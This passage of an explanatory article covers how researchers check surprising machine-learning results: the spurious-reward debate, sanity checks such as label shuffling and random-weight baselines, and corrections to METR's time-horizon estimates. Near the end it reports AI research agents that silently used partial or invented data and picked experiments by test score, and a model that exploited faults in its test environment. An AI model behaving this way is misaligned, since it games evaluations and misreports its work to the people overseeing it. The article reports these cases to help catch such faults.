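With this reward, the model improved steadily on problems with five or ten steps of calculation. It eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable results. Any gains on the five-step problems were small, and they faded on the ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers and penalising right ones quickly ruined the model.

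Wu and colleagues concluded that the original gains came from contamination and not from the model's mathematical strength. Their results do not rule out mathematical strength, because the new problems are not only unseen but also pure arithmetic and much harder for the model. If random rewards help only when a model is already good at the task, they would fail on these problems whether or not contamination caused the original gains. A cleaner test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as those in MATH-500.

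In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem competition test, by 10.2 points. The 2025 problems are newer than the model's training data, and on those, rewards other than the one for correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, but with so few problems it could also be luck.

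The model also seems to have learned more than a list of answers. Shao and colleagues found that it kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in well-known test questions. A model that had only memorised the original answers would have got the new questions wrong. Lambert suspects that Alibaba trained it on questions with the same wording and different numbers. Such training would still inflate a score on MATH-500, but the model would have learned a method for each familiar question.

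### A habit of writing code

Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards strengthen habits the model already has. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output, sometimes very accurately. In one answer, it gave the square root of 117 to more than a dozen decimal places.

Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and those without it 28.0%. During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose as high as 95.6%. If the new code answers were as accurate as the old ones, the score would become

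0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59.5%

This is a gain of about 10 points, or roughly half of the 21.4. In the group's own breakdown, averaged over several kinds of reward, a similar share of the gain (58%) came from problems on which the model switched from plain language to code.

Code can't be the whole explanation. When the group withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, rewarding the format stopped helping, but rewarding incorrect answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. The model may also have learned to repeat itself less.

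For random rewards to favour one habit over another, something in training must be biased, and the group thought it was clipping. Clipping in GRPO limits how far training can move a token's probability from its old value, typically to 20% in either direction. Once the probability has passed a limit, rewards that would push it further have no effect, while those that would push it back still do. Random pushes inside the limits cancel out on average, so the net effect comes from the pushes back.

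Wu and colleagues, who accept this part of the account, give an example with two tokens. A token with a probability of 0.85 can't pass the upper limit, a 20% rise, because that would make its probability 1.02. It can only pass the lower limit, so the bias can only push it up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can pass either limit, and the two effects roughly balance. Over many updates, training would strengthen whatever the model already does most confidently. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that could mean writing code or recalling an answer it has seen.

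This account may also explain why Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or incorrect rewards and often got worse, since they had no comparable habit to strengthen. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

### Attempts to settle it

The clipping explanation has not held up well. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the gains became unreliable and depended on the random seed. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model with the same main settings but different software and prompts, and got nearly the opposite result. Their runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it.

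Chen and colleagues also calculated that the ordinary random updates are at least 17 times as large as the effect of clipping. This doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because random updates largely cancel out over time while a small, steady effect accumulates. In the ideal case, a steady effect 17 times smaller would equal the accumulated random updates after 17², or 289, steps, and the original training took 300. The contradictory training runs are stronger evidence against the clipping theory. They also suggest that results with random rewards vary too much between runs for a single run to show what caused them.

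Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help strong models. They report gains for QwQ-32B and for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, but not for the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Their theory measures how much of the useful signal random rewards destroy. If *c* of the *G* answers in a group are correct, the expected loss is

*c*(*G* − *c*) / *G*

For a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. This can explain why training disturbs a strong model less. But the loss equals the total signal that correct rewards would have provided, so the average push that remains is zero. The theory doesn't explain why a strong model should improve.

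The gain for the Llama version may have the same problem as the original result, a starting score that was measured too low. Its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% before training broke down. Even the higher score is below the 84.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured for R1-Distill 1.5B, a much smaller model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge contamination in the Llama version's background too, which makes it a weak test of whether random rewards work without contamination.

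Studies from 2026 added more varied evidence but did not identify a single cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that random rewards switch Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports an effect that recall of the training problems can't explain, because the training contained no problems. The researchers gave a version of OLMo-2 strings of random tokens, with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem and write the final answer on a marked line, and decided the rewards by coin toss. The model's accuracy on real held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different when the researchers left out the instruction.

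The model can't have learned mathematics from random tokens. It may have learned to follow the instruction, including the required answer format. If so, 20.5% was another starting score that understated the model's ability. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, so the effect probably isn't limited to one model family, but it depends on the prompt and on what the model could already do.

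*Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, treats the cause as unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. The explanations are also compatible. For example, a bad template could hide answers that the model remembers, and almost any training that helps it work around the template would then reveal them.

### What is left of the claim

Other researchers could reproduce the rise on MATH-500 from the same low starting score. Most of it was probably ability that a better prompt would have shown without any training. The paper was startling because random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, against 29.1 for correct rewards. But correct rewards do far better than random ones from the higher baseline, and they were the only ones to help consistently on the new arithmetic problems.

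Shao and colleagues first suggested that training with random rewards brought out useful reasoning from the model's earlier training, not that the rewards taught it mathematics. They also warned other researchers not to rely on Qwen models alone. That warning has held up, and they strengthened it in February 2026 by adding to their abstract that gains from random rewards can appear on Qwen models without reflecting "genuine capability improvements". The ICML conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends random rewards as a control. If a new training method raises a score no more than random rewards do, the rise is not evidence that its rewards taught the model anything.

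The easiest check was to test the untrained model with a second prompt, which takes one run through 500 questions and no training. The run with no rewards couldn't reveal the problem, because its score stayed at the same misleading 49.4%. Shao and colleagues had already tried a second prompt when they added the sentence about Python, and it produced 15 of the 21.4 points without any training. They took this as support for their theory about code, but it was also a sign that their baseline was too low.

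## Checks to run before believing a result

Checks on a surprising result can take anywhere from a minute to several days, so it makes sense to start with the quickest. It also makes sense to mix different kinds, because each check misses some bugs.

### A prediction written in advance

Surprise is easier to judge if the researcher writes down, before the run, the result she expects and a range she is 90% sure will contain it. Otherwise, she could easily persuade herself afterwards that the result had always been plausible. Suppose she expects a new method to gain 1 point, with a range from −1 to 3, and then measures a gain of 9. On a bell curve, a 90% range extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the mean, so her standard deviation is about 1.2 points, and the result is more than six standard deviations above what she expected.

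The calculation is reliable only if her ranges are well calibrated. If just 12 of her last 20 results fell inside them, she is overconfident, and a result outside the range is weaker evidence of a bug than it seems.

In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, Karpathy builds a model one piece at a time, predicts the effect of each piece, and investigates if the prediction fails. Blind analysis is a stricter version of this precaution. It hides the result until the researcher has settled on a method of analysis.

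### Checks that take minutes

Reiter recommends looking by hand at the data, the model's outputs and the output of the evaluation. He estimates that an hour or two will find many problems, though not all. One of his PhD students read some of the training data for a research competition and found that much of it made no sense, so she and Reiter agreed that entering would waste her time. The ReproHum project found bugs, reporting errors or similar faults in all five papers whose experiments its members repeated.

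The best place to inspect the data is immediately before they enter the model, because processing may have introduced errors that aren't in earlier copies. For a language model, this means decoding the token IDs back into text, which exposes a wrong chat template or a document that stops halfway.

If a fault affects 10% of the answers, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one affected answer. If it affects 1%, the chance is only 18%. When two models are being compared, reading the answers to questions that only one of them got right is more efficient than reading a random sample.

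Reading a sample doesn't reveal missing data, so the researcher should also count the examples after each processing step. Duvenaud (2013), in *Sanity Checks*, describes a published study of prawn behaviour based on 102 experiments. A loop in the code was meant to thin the measurements within each experiment, but each pass threw away half the experiments instead. After seven passes, only one experiment was left. The researchers later fixed the code and republished the paper.

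**Check the loss at the start.** An untrained network that chooses among *K* classes should give each one a probability of about 1/*K*. The loss on an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so it should start near ln *K*:

- 1.39 for 4 classes,
- 2.30 for 10 classes,
- 10.8 for a language model with 50,000 tokens to choose from.

If a ten-class network starts with a loss of 9, its initial weights are probably too large, which makes it produce confident wrong predictions before any training. If it starts at 1.15, half the inputs may be padding that the program counts as having zero loss. For a model that is already partly trained, the right comparison is the loss other people report for it. That comparison would have exposed the transposed matrices in the gpt-oss model. The starting loss can't reveal wrong labels or leakage, because an untrained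 network performs equally badly whatever the labels are.

To **overfit one small batch**, the researcher switches off dropout and any random changes to the data, then trains on two to ten examples, aiming for a loss of almost zero. If the loss stays well above zero, the gradient may not be reaching some of the weights, or the same input may appear twice with different labels. The check misses most labelling errors, because a network can memorise wrong labels as easily as right ones. It also misses leakage, which makes the check easier to pass.

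**Checking dependencies with gradients.** Karpathy's recipe includes a test for information that leaks between the examples in a batch. The researcher adds up the model's outputs for one example and calculates the gradient of that sum with respect to every input in the batch. Only that example's own input should have a non-zero gradient. The same test can find a missing attention mask in a language model, whose prediction after the fifth token should depend only on the first five. Some networks average over the batch by design during training, so they have to be tested in evaluation mode.

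To confirm that a test used the intended checkpoint and prompt, the program should print the checkpoint's path, its checksum (a short code calculated from the file's contents) and the full text of one prompt. If two supposedly different models give identical answers to 20 open-ended prompts, the program has probably loaded the same weights twice. A matching checksum won't reveal an error that was already in the file when it was saved.

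A researcher can test the scoring code by **scoring the answer key** as if a model had written it. The correct answers should score 100%, and random answers should score no better than guessing. This would have caught the fault with decimals in DROP, provided the correct answers also went through the step that cut off the models' answers. It would have missed the fault with whole numbers, which depended on what the model wrote after the answer, so the test should also include the kind of text that real models write around their answers.

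### Checks that take hours

Shuffling the labels is a good test for some kinds of leakage. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels before any other processing and runs the rest of the experiment unchanged. The inputs no longer predict the labels, so test accuracy should be about 10% for ten equally common classes. With 1,000 test examples, accuracy typically varies by about one point by chance, so 11% is no concern but 15% suggests a leak. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers on shuffled labels. The classifiers memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than guessing on test images.

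Shuffling the labels catches feature selection done on the training and test data together, as long as the shuffling comes before the selection. It misses a feature that reveals the label. For example, a prescription for blood pressure tablets can reveal a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but it no longer predicts the diagnoses once they are shuffled, so accuracy falls to chance as it would in a sound experiment.

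Blanking the input means training and testing the model with every input set to zero. The blanked model should do no better than always choosing the most common class, and clearly worse than the normal model. If both models score the same, the normal model isn't using its input, perhaps because the program never passes it on. In a multiple-choice test for a language model, the researcher can delete the questions and leave the options. A model that still gets 45% right with four options, where random guessing would average 25%, is picking up clues from the options or has seen the test before. Blanking can't reveal leaks inside the input, because it removes them too.

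Duvenaud also suggests simple methods and artificial datasets that expose particular faults without anyone reading the code:

| Comparison | Healthy outcome | What a bad outcome points to |
|---|---|---|
| Guess at random | Score equals chance | Bug in the evaluation code |
| Always give the most common answer | Score well below the model's | The test is too easy |
| Copy the label of the most similar training example | Score below the model's, with no near-identical pairs | Mistake in splitting training and test data |
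| Use a dataset that is trivial to predict | Nearly perfect score | Major bug in the method |
| Use a dataset with no signal | Score equals chance | Bug in the evaluation code |
| Shift and rescale the data | Unchanged score | Bug in the model code |

The last row applies only to methods that are supposed to ignore the units of measurement.

Reproducing a published score tests the whole harness at once. If a model's published score is 62% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a score from 59% to 65% is acceptable. In the random-reward experiments, the untrained model's score was about seven standard errors below another group's measurement. This check can catch a wrong template, length limit or checkpoint, but not contamination or a fault that the published harness also has.

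When the surprising result is that a change had no effect, the researcher needs a positive control, a case with a known effect that a working experiment must detect. If removing half of a model's layers seems to make no difference, she can remove all of them, which should reduce the score to chance. To check whether the experiment can detect a small effect, she can make 30 correct answers wrong on a 1,000-question test and see whether the analysis shows a drop of 3 percentage points. If she changes the answers after the model has written them, she tests only the scoring and the analysis, not the code that was supposed to remove the layers.

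### Replacing the trained model with a random one

Interpretability researchers can also run their method on a network with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so if the method's explanations of it look just as good, its explanations of the trained network aren't evidence of what that network has learned.

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its answer. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps. With guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, the maps didn't change even when the whole network was random. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test.

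Judging the maps by eye was unreliable. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several groups of layers had been randomized. But these maps also show whether each part of the image counts for or against the answer. When the comparison included that information, the correlation with the original map dropped to zero almost immediately.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of a sanity check depends on the task. In its experiments, guided backpropagation passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The objection is fair, because in a picture of a single bird, a method that traces outlines will highlight the bird whatever the network has learned, so a good map and a useless one can look alike.

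Researchers applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in 2025. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a language model's activations (the numbers passing through it) as combinations of a few entries from a long list of "features". Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept, such as legal terminology. To score a feature, they have a language model describe the texts in which the feature is active, then test whether that description is enough to identify the words that activate it in other texts.

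In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. They scored 100 features from each autoencoder for interpretability. In many settings, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models, especially among the larger models. They also tested a version that received fresh random noise in place of each word. Its scores were close to chance, so the scoring method could at least produce low scores.

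In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, one reply pointed out that the sample features from a model with random weights each responded to a single token. Such features are the easiest to describe, and even a random network keeps them because it always receives the same word as the same numbers. The reply added that Anthropic had tried random weights on a one-layer model in 2023 and couldn't make much sense of the features that responded to more than one token.

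Heap and colleagues had measured this difference themselves. In the random models, features tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while in the later layers of the trained models they responded to a wider range. They claim only that a high average score doesn't prove an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The differences were small:

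| Measure | Autoencoder with random parts | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing what the model knows | 0.73 | 0.72 |

One of the three baselines was only partly random, because it let each feature's direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point. That leaves room for real learning, so its good scores are weaker evidence than those of the fully frozen baselines.

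In the same paper, Korznikov and colleagues ran a positive control on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known features. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features to find. All four reproduced the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. In an easier version, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. This makes the other autoencoders' failures more informative, because it shows that the easier task was possible.

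*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. They found brain regions that appeared to respond, because they hadn't corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper recommends choosing a control that fits the claim. Randomising every weight tests whether training matters, while randomising one block tests whether that block matters. Beating a random network is still weak evidence for an explanation, since several incompatible explanations may all do so.

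One random network isn't enough to show how much scores vary by chance. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) describes an attempt to set thresholds from seven control scores. Some thresholds were above every control score, and others were below several of them.

### Checks that take days

In an independent reimplementation, a second person writes the experiment again from a written description, without seeing the original code. The two versions should agree to within the noise. If they don't, the pair can follow one example through both programs to find where the numbers diverge. The check catches most coding errors but misses faults in the data, the shared libraries or the description. Rewriting only the suspicious part, such as the scorer, is often enough. Karpathy uses a small version of this check in everyday work, writing a calculation first as a slow, simple loop and then making sure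 the fast version gives the same result.

A colleague with access to the code and raw outputs can also look for the most mundane explanation that fits the numbers. The result passes this check if the researcher can use data to rule out each explanation the colleague proposes, but not if the colleague merely says it looks fine. Someone outside the project is often a better choice, because a colleague on the same project may share the researcher's assumptions.

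Finally, the researcher can test another prediction that should hold only if the effect is real. If a training method improves arithmetic, it should also help on newly generated problems, which no model can have memorised. If this prediction would succeed 90% of the time when the improvement is real and 15% of the time when it comes from memorisation, success multiplies the odds of a real improvement by six. Repeating the experiment with a new seed is a much weaker test, since most bugs would produce the same result again.

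### When to stop checking

No number of checks can rule out every bug, so the researcher has to stop when another one would cost more than it is likely to save. On average, a check saves

*p* × *d* × *L*

where *p* is the current probability of a bug, *d* is the share of the remaining bugs that the check would catch, and *L* is the cost of being wrong. If the cost of the check is *c*, it is worth running when *p* is greater than *c* / (*dL*).

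| Cost of being wrong | One-hour check that catches 50% | 24-hour check that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | Run it if *p* is above 5% | Never worth it |
| 400 hours | Above 0.5% | Above 10% |
| 4,000 hours | Above 0.05% | Above 1% |

Each passed check lowers *p*, so eventually no remaining check is worth running. A second check of the same kind also has a much lower *d* than the first.

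These inputs are guesses, but an estimate of *L* within a factor of ten is often good enough to make the decision. *L* also changes with how the result is used. A mistake that might waste a week in a private notebook can waste years of other groups' time if they build on a paper that contains it. A researcher who was right to stop checking may therefore need to start again before publishing.

### One result from start to finish

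Suppose a researcher has 6,000 customer complaints in ten equally common categories. Her classifier, trained on 5,000 of them, puts 78% of the other 1,000 in the right category. She then doubles the data by adding a slightly reworded copy of every complaint, made by translating it into French and back. She expects a score of 80% and is 90% confident the score will fall between 77% and 83%, but the new classifier scores 93%.

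The quick checks all pass. The 20 outputs she reads look right, the loss starts at 2.31, the network can memorise eight complaints, and she has loaded the right checkpoint. Then she shuffles the labels of the original complaints and reruns everything, including the translation. The score should be 10%, but it is 54%.

A classifier can do that well on random labels only if it has seen them. She reads the code that splits the data and finds that it makes the reworded copies before setting aside the test complaints. About five in six test complaints therefore have a reworded version in the training data with the same label. If she had shuffled the labels after making the copies, those versions would have had unrelated labels, and the score would have been 10%, which would have looked normal.

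She corrects the order so that only training complaints have copies, and the score drops to 84%. That is still slightly above her range, so she trains the old and new versions three more times each with new seeds. The old version averages 78% and the new one 82%, which is within the range she wrote down.

She now puts the probability of another bug at 10%. A colleague is about to spend 40 hours building on the result. If he could catch 30% of the remaining bugs by reviewing her work for an hour, the review would save 0.1 × 0.3 × 40 = 1.2 hours on average, so it is barely worth doing. A 24-hour reimplementation that catches 60% would save only 2.4 hours, so she skips it. If the company planned to spend 4,000 hours on a new complaints system because of her result, the reimplementation would save about 240 hours, and she should do it.

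### When an AI agent writes the experiment

AI agents now write a lot of experiment code, and they make some of the same mistakes as people. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can take a research project from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems could not have seen it before.

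To find out whether the systems used test data in training, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that hadn't trained on test data should then score no higher than about 80% or 70%, so a higher score would suggest that it had. They found no sign of this. But both systems sometimes used only part of the data, or made up their own, without mentioning it in the resulting paper. Both also chose which experiments to report partly by their test scores, which inflates results just as reporting the best of several runs does.

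A reader would have had little chance of noticing these faults from the finished papers. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Coding models have improved a great deal since 2025, so current systems may make these mistakes less often, but the write-up alone is still not enough to judge their work.

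Leakage in code written by models seems fairly uncommon, at least on standard tasks. In *ML2B* (2025), an automatic check of 2,520 machine learning programs written by models flagged fewer than 10% for leakage. About half of those flags were false alarms, which left about 4% of the programs with a possible leak. Some programs also processed the training and validation data differently.

Several groups have tried to automate the search for such errors. *MLE-STAR* (2025) describes a coding agent with one checker for leakage and another for data files that the program has ignored. Its developers added these checkers after seeing both problems in scripts written by models. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a tool that detects three types of leakage with 92.9% accuracy, but argues that software should refuse to run a leaking program, because people still make these errors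 after knowing how to avoid them for over a decade. Such a rule can't help if a language model saw the test questions in its original training.

A supervisor who can't read all of an agent's code should at least inspect

- the number of examples the program used, compared with the number it received,
- every place where the program reads the test data, including the step that chooses which run to report,
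- the full list of runs, including failed and abandoned ones,
- the metric, in case the agent has replaced the one requested,
- a random sample of raw outputs with their scores.

The researcher should also run at least one check with a known answer, such as shuffled labels, and keep the check's code where the agent can't edit it. This is a good precaution because GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in its test environment when METR tested it.

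Agents can also speed up time-consuming checks. A reimplementation that takes a person three days may take an agent an hour, which makes it worth doing for far less important results. The agent doing the reimplementation should get only the written description, and preferably run on a different model from the agent that wrote the original code, because two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake.

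## AI safety findings revised after errors were found

AI safety researchers study whether AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of their evidence consists of measurements of what current models can do and forecasts of what later models will do. Some of these numbers were wrong when they first appeared. In the two best-documented cases, the people who made the mistake have confirmed it and explained how it happened.

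### The penalty in METR's time horizons

On 20 February 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart of 50% time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. The first estimate was about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Blockchain News (2026), which cites METR's announcement. On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations, according to the update log in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The corrected estimate is 11 hours and 59 minutes, about 17% lower.

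The estimate comes from about 230 tasks, most of them in software. METR measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it, which ranges from one second to more than 20 hours. The model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. METR sets out the formula in a post on its modelling assumptions. Rearranged slightly, it is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

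where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the slope. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *t* / *h* is 1 and the success rate is one half. With a large β, the model goes abruptly from almost always succeeding to almost always failing as tasks get longer. With a small β, the decline is gradual.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. The 80% horizon, for example, is *h* divided by 4^(1/β). For Opus 4.6 it is about 70 minutes, so the slope β is roughly 0.6.

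To fit the curve, a program looks for the *h* and β that make the observed results most probable. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, and the program should simply have made it as large as possible. Until 3 March it maximised something else:

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The second term is a penalty that grows with the slope, so the program chose flatter curves than the ones that best fit the results. Adding such a penalty is called regularization, and analysts often do it on purpose to keep a fit from following the noise in a small dataset. But this penalty pulled the slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that a model does equally well on one-second and 20-hour tasks. METR says that pulling the slope in that direction was not well motivated.

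### Why strong models gained and weak ones lost

For strong models, a flatter curve implies a longer horizon because most of the tasks are short enough for these models to do well on. The results show clearly how often a strong model succeeds on, say, one-hour tasks, but few tasks are long enough to show where its success rate drops to 50%, and none takes more than 30 hours. The program has to extend the curve to that point, and a flatter curve reaches it at a longer task length.

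Most tasks are too hard for a weak model, so the program instead extends the curve back towards shorter tasks, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a shorter length. The table shows two made-up models whose success rate on one-hour tasks is known exactly.

| Model | 50% horizon with a slope of 0.65 | 50% horizon with a slope of 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (solves 80% of one-hour tasks) | 8.4 hours | 10.1 hours |
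| Weak (solves 20% of one-hour tasks) | 7.1 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

METR found the same pattern in real results, though the effects were less regular because these don't fix the curve at a single point. The penalty had raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak ones and changed those in between less. The fix reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had also made the 80% horizons too short for nearly all models, including the strongest.

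METR fixed the problem by changing the 10 in the formula to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter.

METR didn't say in its post who found the mistake or whether an odd result prompted the search. The Opus 4.6 estimate was surprising, though. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), a METR employee wrote that the previous leader, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours and had come out only two and a half months earlier. In January the employee had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but a few weeks later that already felt much too conservative.

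But the employee was reacting to the corrected figure of about 12 hours. A jump from 5 hours to 12 is nearly as startling as one from 5 to 14.5, so the penalty accounts for only a small part of the surprise. An analyst who distrusted the first estimate and looked for a bug would have found one, and could easily have concluded that it explained the whole jump. Rerunning the analysis after fixing a bug shows how much of the surprising result remains.

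The error is also small compared with the pace of change. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis of the same results, estimates that time horizons double about every 4.3 months. At that rate, they would grow from 12 hours to 14.5 hours in about five weeks. Opus 4.6 still had the longest 50% horizon on METR's chart after the correction.

### Choices that moved the estimate further than the mistake

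METR then looked for other problems, because a model with one clear mistake might contain more. It mostly found choices that an analyst could defend either way. Several change the estimate for Opus 4.6 by more than the penalty did. Every figure in the table after the second starts from the corrected model.

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| First published, with the penalty | 14.5 hours |
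| Penalty removed | 12.0 hours |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | About 9 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
| Rough allowance for errors in the task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Public tasks left out, with the same allowance | 5.3 hours |

The step from 14.5 hours to 12 is the only one that corrects an error.

The third row is a diagnostic test, not a proposal. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a very short task. This made the model's record strictly better, yet its horizon fell by three hours. The cause is the shape of the curve, which predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. If the predicted chance of success is 99.9%, a single failure lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, compared with only 0.7 at even odds. Real models sometimes fail easy tasks, and the program fits a flatter curve to reduce this loss, which moves the 50%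 point to longer tasks, just as the penalty did. Without those failures, the curve can be steeper, which shortens the horizon.

Before it corrected the penalty, METR had described a related weakness in a January 2026 note on the limits of the measure. A curve with two parameters can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model's 80% horizon can go down when the model gets better at the hardest tasks (METR, 2026). A more flexible curve would help, but there were too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

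METR thinks the 40% drop in the row without public tasks mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result, rather than contamination. Opus 4.6's gains over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and its success rate on one of them rose from 0% to 100%. METR thinks the model really is good at this type of problem. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation.

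Errors in the task lengths are harder to dismiss. For the January 2026 version of the task suite, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks listed at eight hours or more. The other 26 lengths are estimates. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could take four. The longest tasks are also likely to be listed as the longest partly because someone overestimated them, just as the best of several noisy scores is usually too high. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise to the lengths, measuring how much the horizon changed and extrapolating back to no noise. It considers the result very uncertain and can't rule out a true reduction in the horizon anywhere from 0% to 60%.

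METR also compared different curves by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best version gave every model the same slope, which produces an estimate of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6. So it may have been reasonable to constrain the slope, but by pulling it towards the average of the other models instead of towards zero.

All the alternatives lie within the 95% confidence interval that Planned Obsolescence gives for the corrected estimate, 5.3 to 66 hours, though the lowest is barely inside it. A reader who took the first interval seriously had no reason to change their mind about Opus 4.6 when the estimate fell to 12 hours, but the correction mattered more to anyone who had quoted 14.5 hours by itself.

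### A dispute that looks like an error

The outside reanalysis also contains a much more serious charge, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on what an 80% horizon should mean and doesn't involve a bug.

Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The reanalysis therefore estimates a separate difficulty for each task and distinguishes two kinds of 80% horizon. The "typical" horizon is the length at which the model solves a task of average difficulty 80% of the time, and the "marginal" horizon is the length at which it would solve 80% of tasks picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. For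 Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reanalysis gives a typical horizon of about 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute, compared with the roughly 15 minutes METR had reported.

The reanalysis argued that METR's method roughly computes the typical horizon, but that anyone using the figure in practice needs the marginal horizon. METR staff replied in the comments that they fit their curve to all the tasks near each length, both easy and hard, so it is already closer to the marginal definition. The critic then agreed that the reanalysis had misdescribed METR's method.

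That settled one point but not the main disagreement. A statistician who works with METR also prefers the marginal definition and had built a model with a separate difficulty for each task, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as *long* as METR's. He suspects the two analyses differ because many task lengths are only guesses. If someone guesses that a task takes four hours and it really takes one, the reanalysis treats the task as surprisingly easy for its length. Such mistakes make tasks look more varied in difficulty than they are, which shortens the marginal horizon.

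The penalty on the slope was an error because nobody at METR would defend it once they knew the program was applying it. The disagreement over the 80% horizon comes from analysts' choices. One analyst gets a figure far below METR's and another gets a figure above it, using similar definitions and overlapping data, and both can give reasons for their choices. Measuring more task lengths would help decide between them, but correcting a line of code won't. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol also differ because of a choice about how to count cheating, not because of a mistake.

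An error and a disagreement about method can be hard to tell apart from outside, since both begin with someone announcing that a published number is wrong by a large factor. One test is whether the original researchers would get the new number if they ran the analysis as they intended. They did in the case of the penalty, but they wouldn't for the 80% horizon, because the critic also wants a different analysis.

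### The Chinchilla scaling law

Forecasters estimating what future models will be able to do often start from scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trains on. The best known comes from a 2022 paper by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computing. They concluded that a developer who doubles the size of a model should also double its training text. Following this rule, they trained a model called Chinchilla, using about 20 tokens per parameter.

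The paper reached its recommendation by three methods, and the third one contained an error. It fits this formula to the results of the training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

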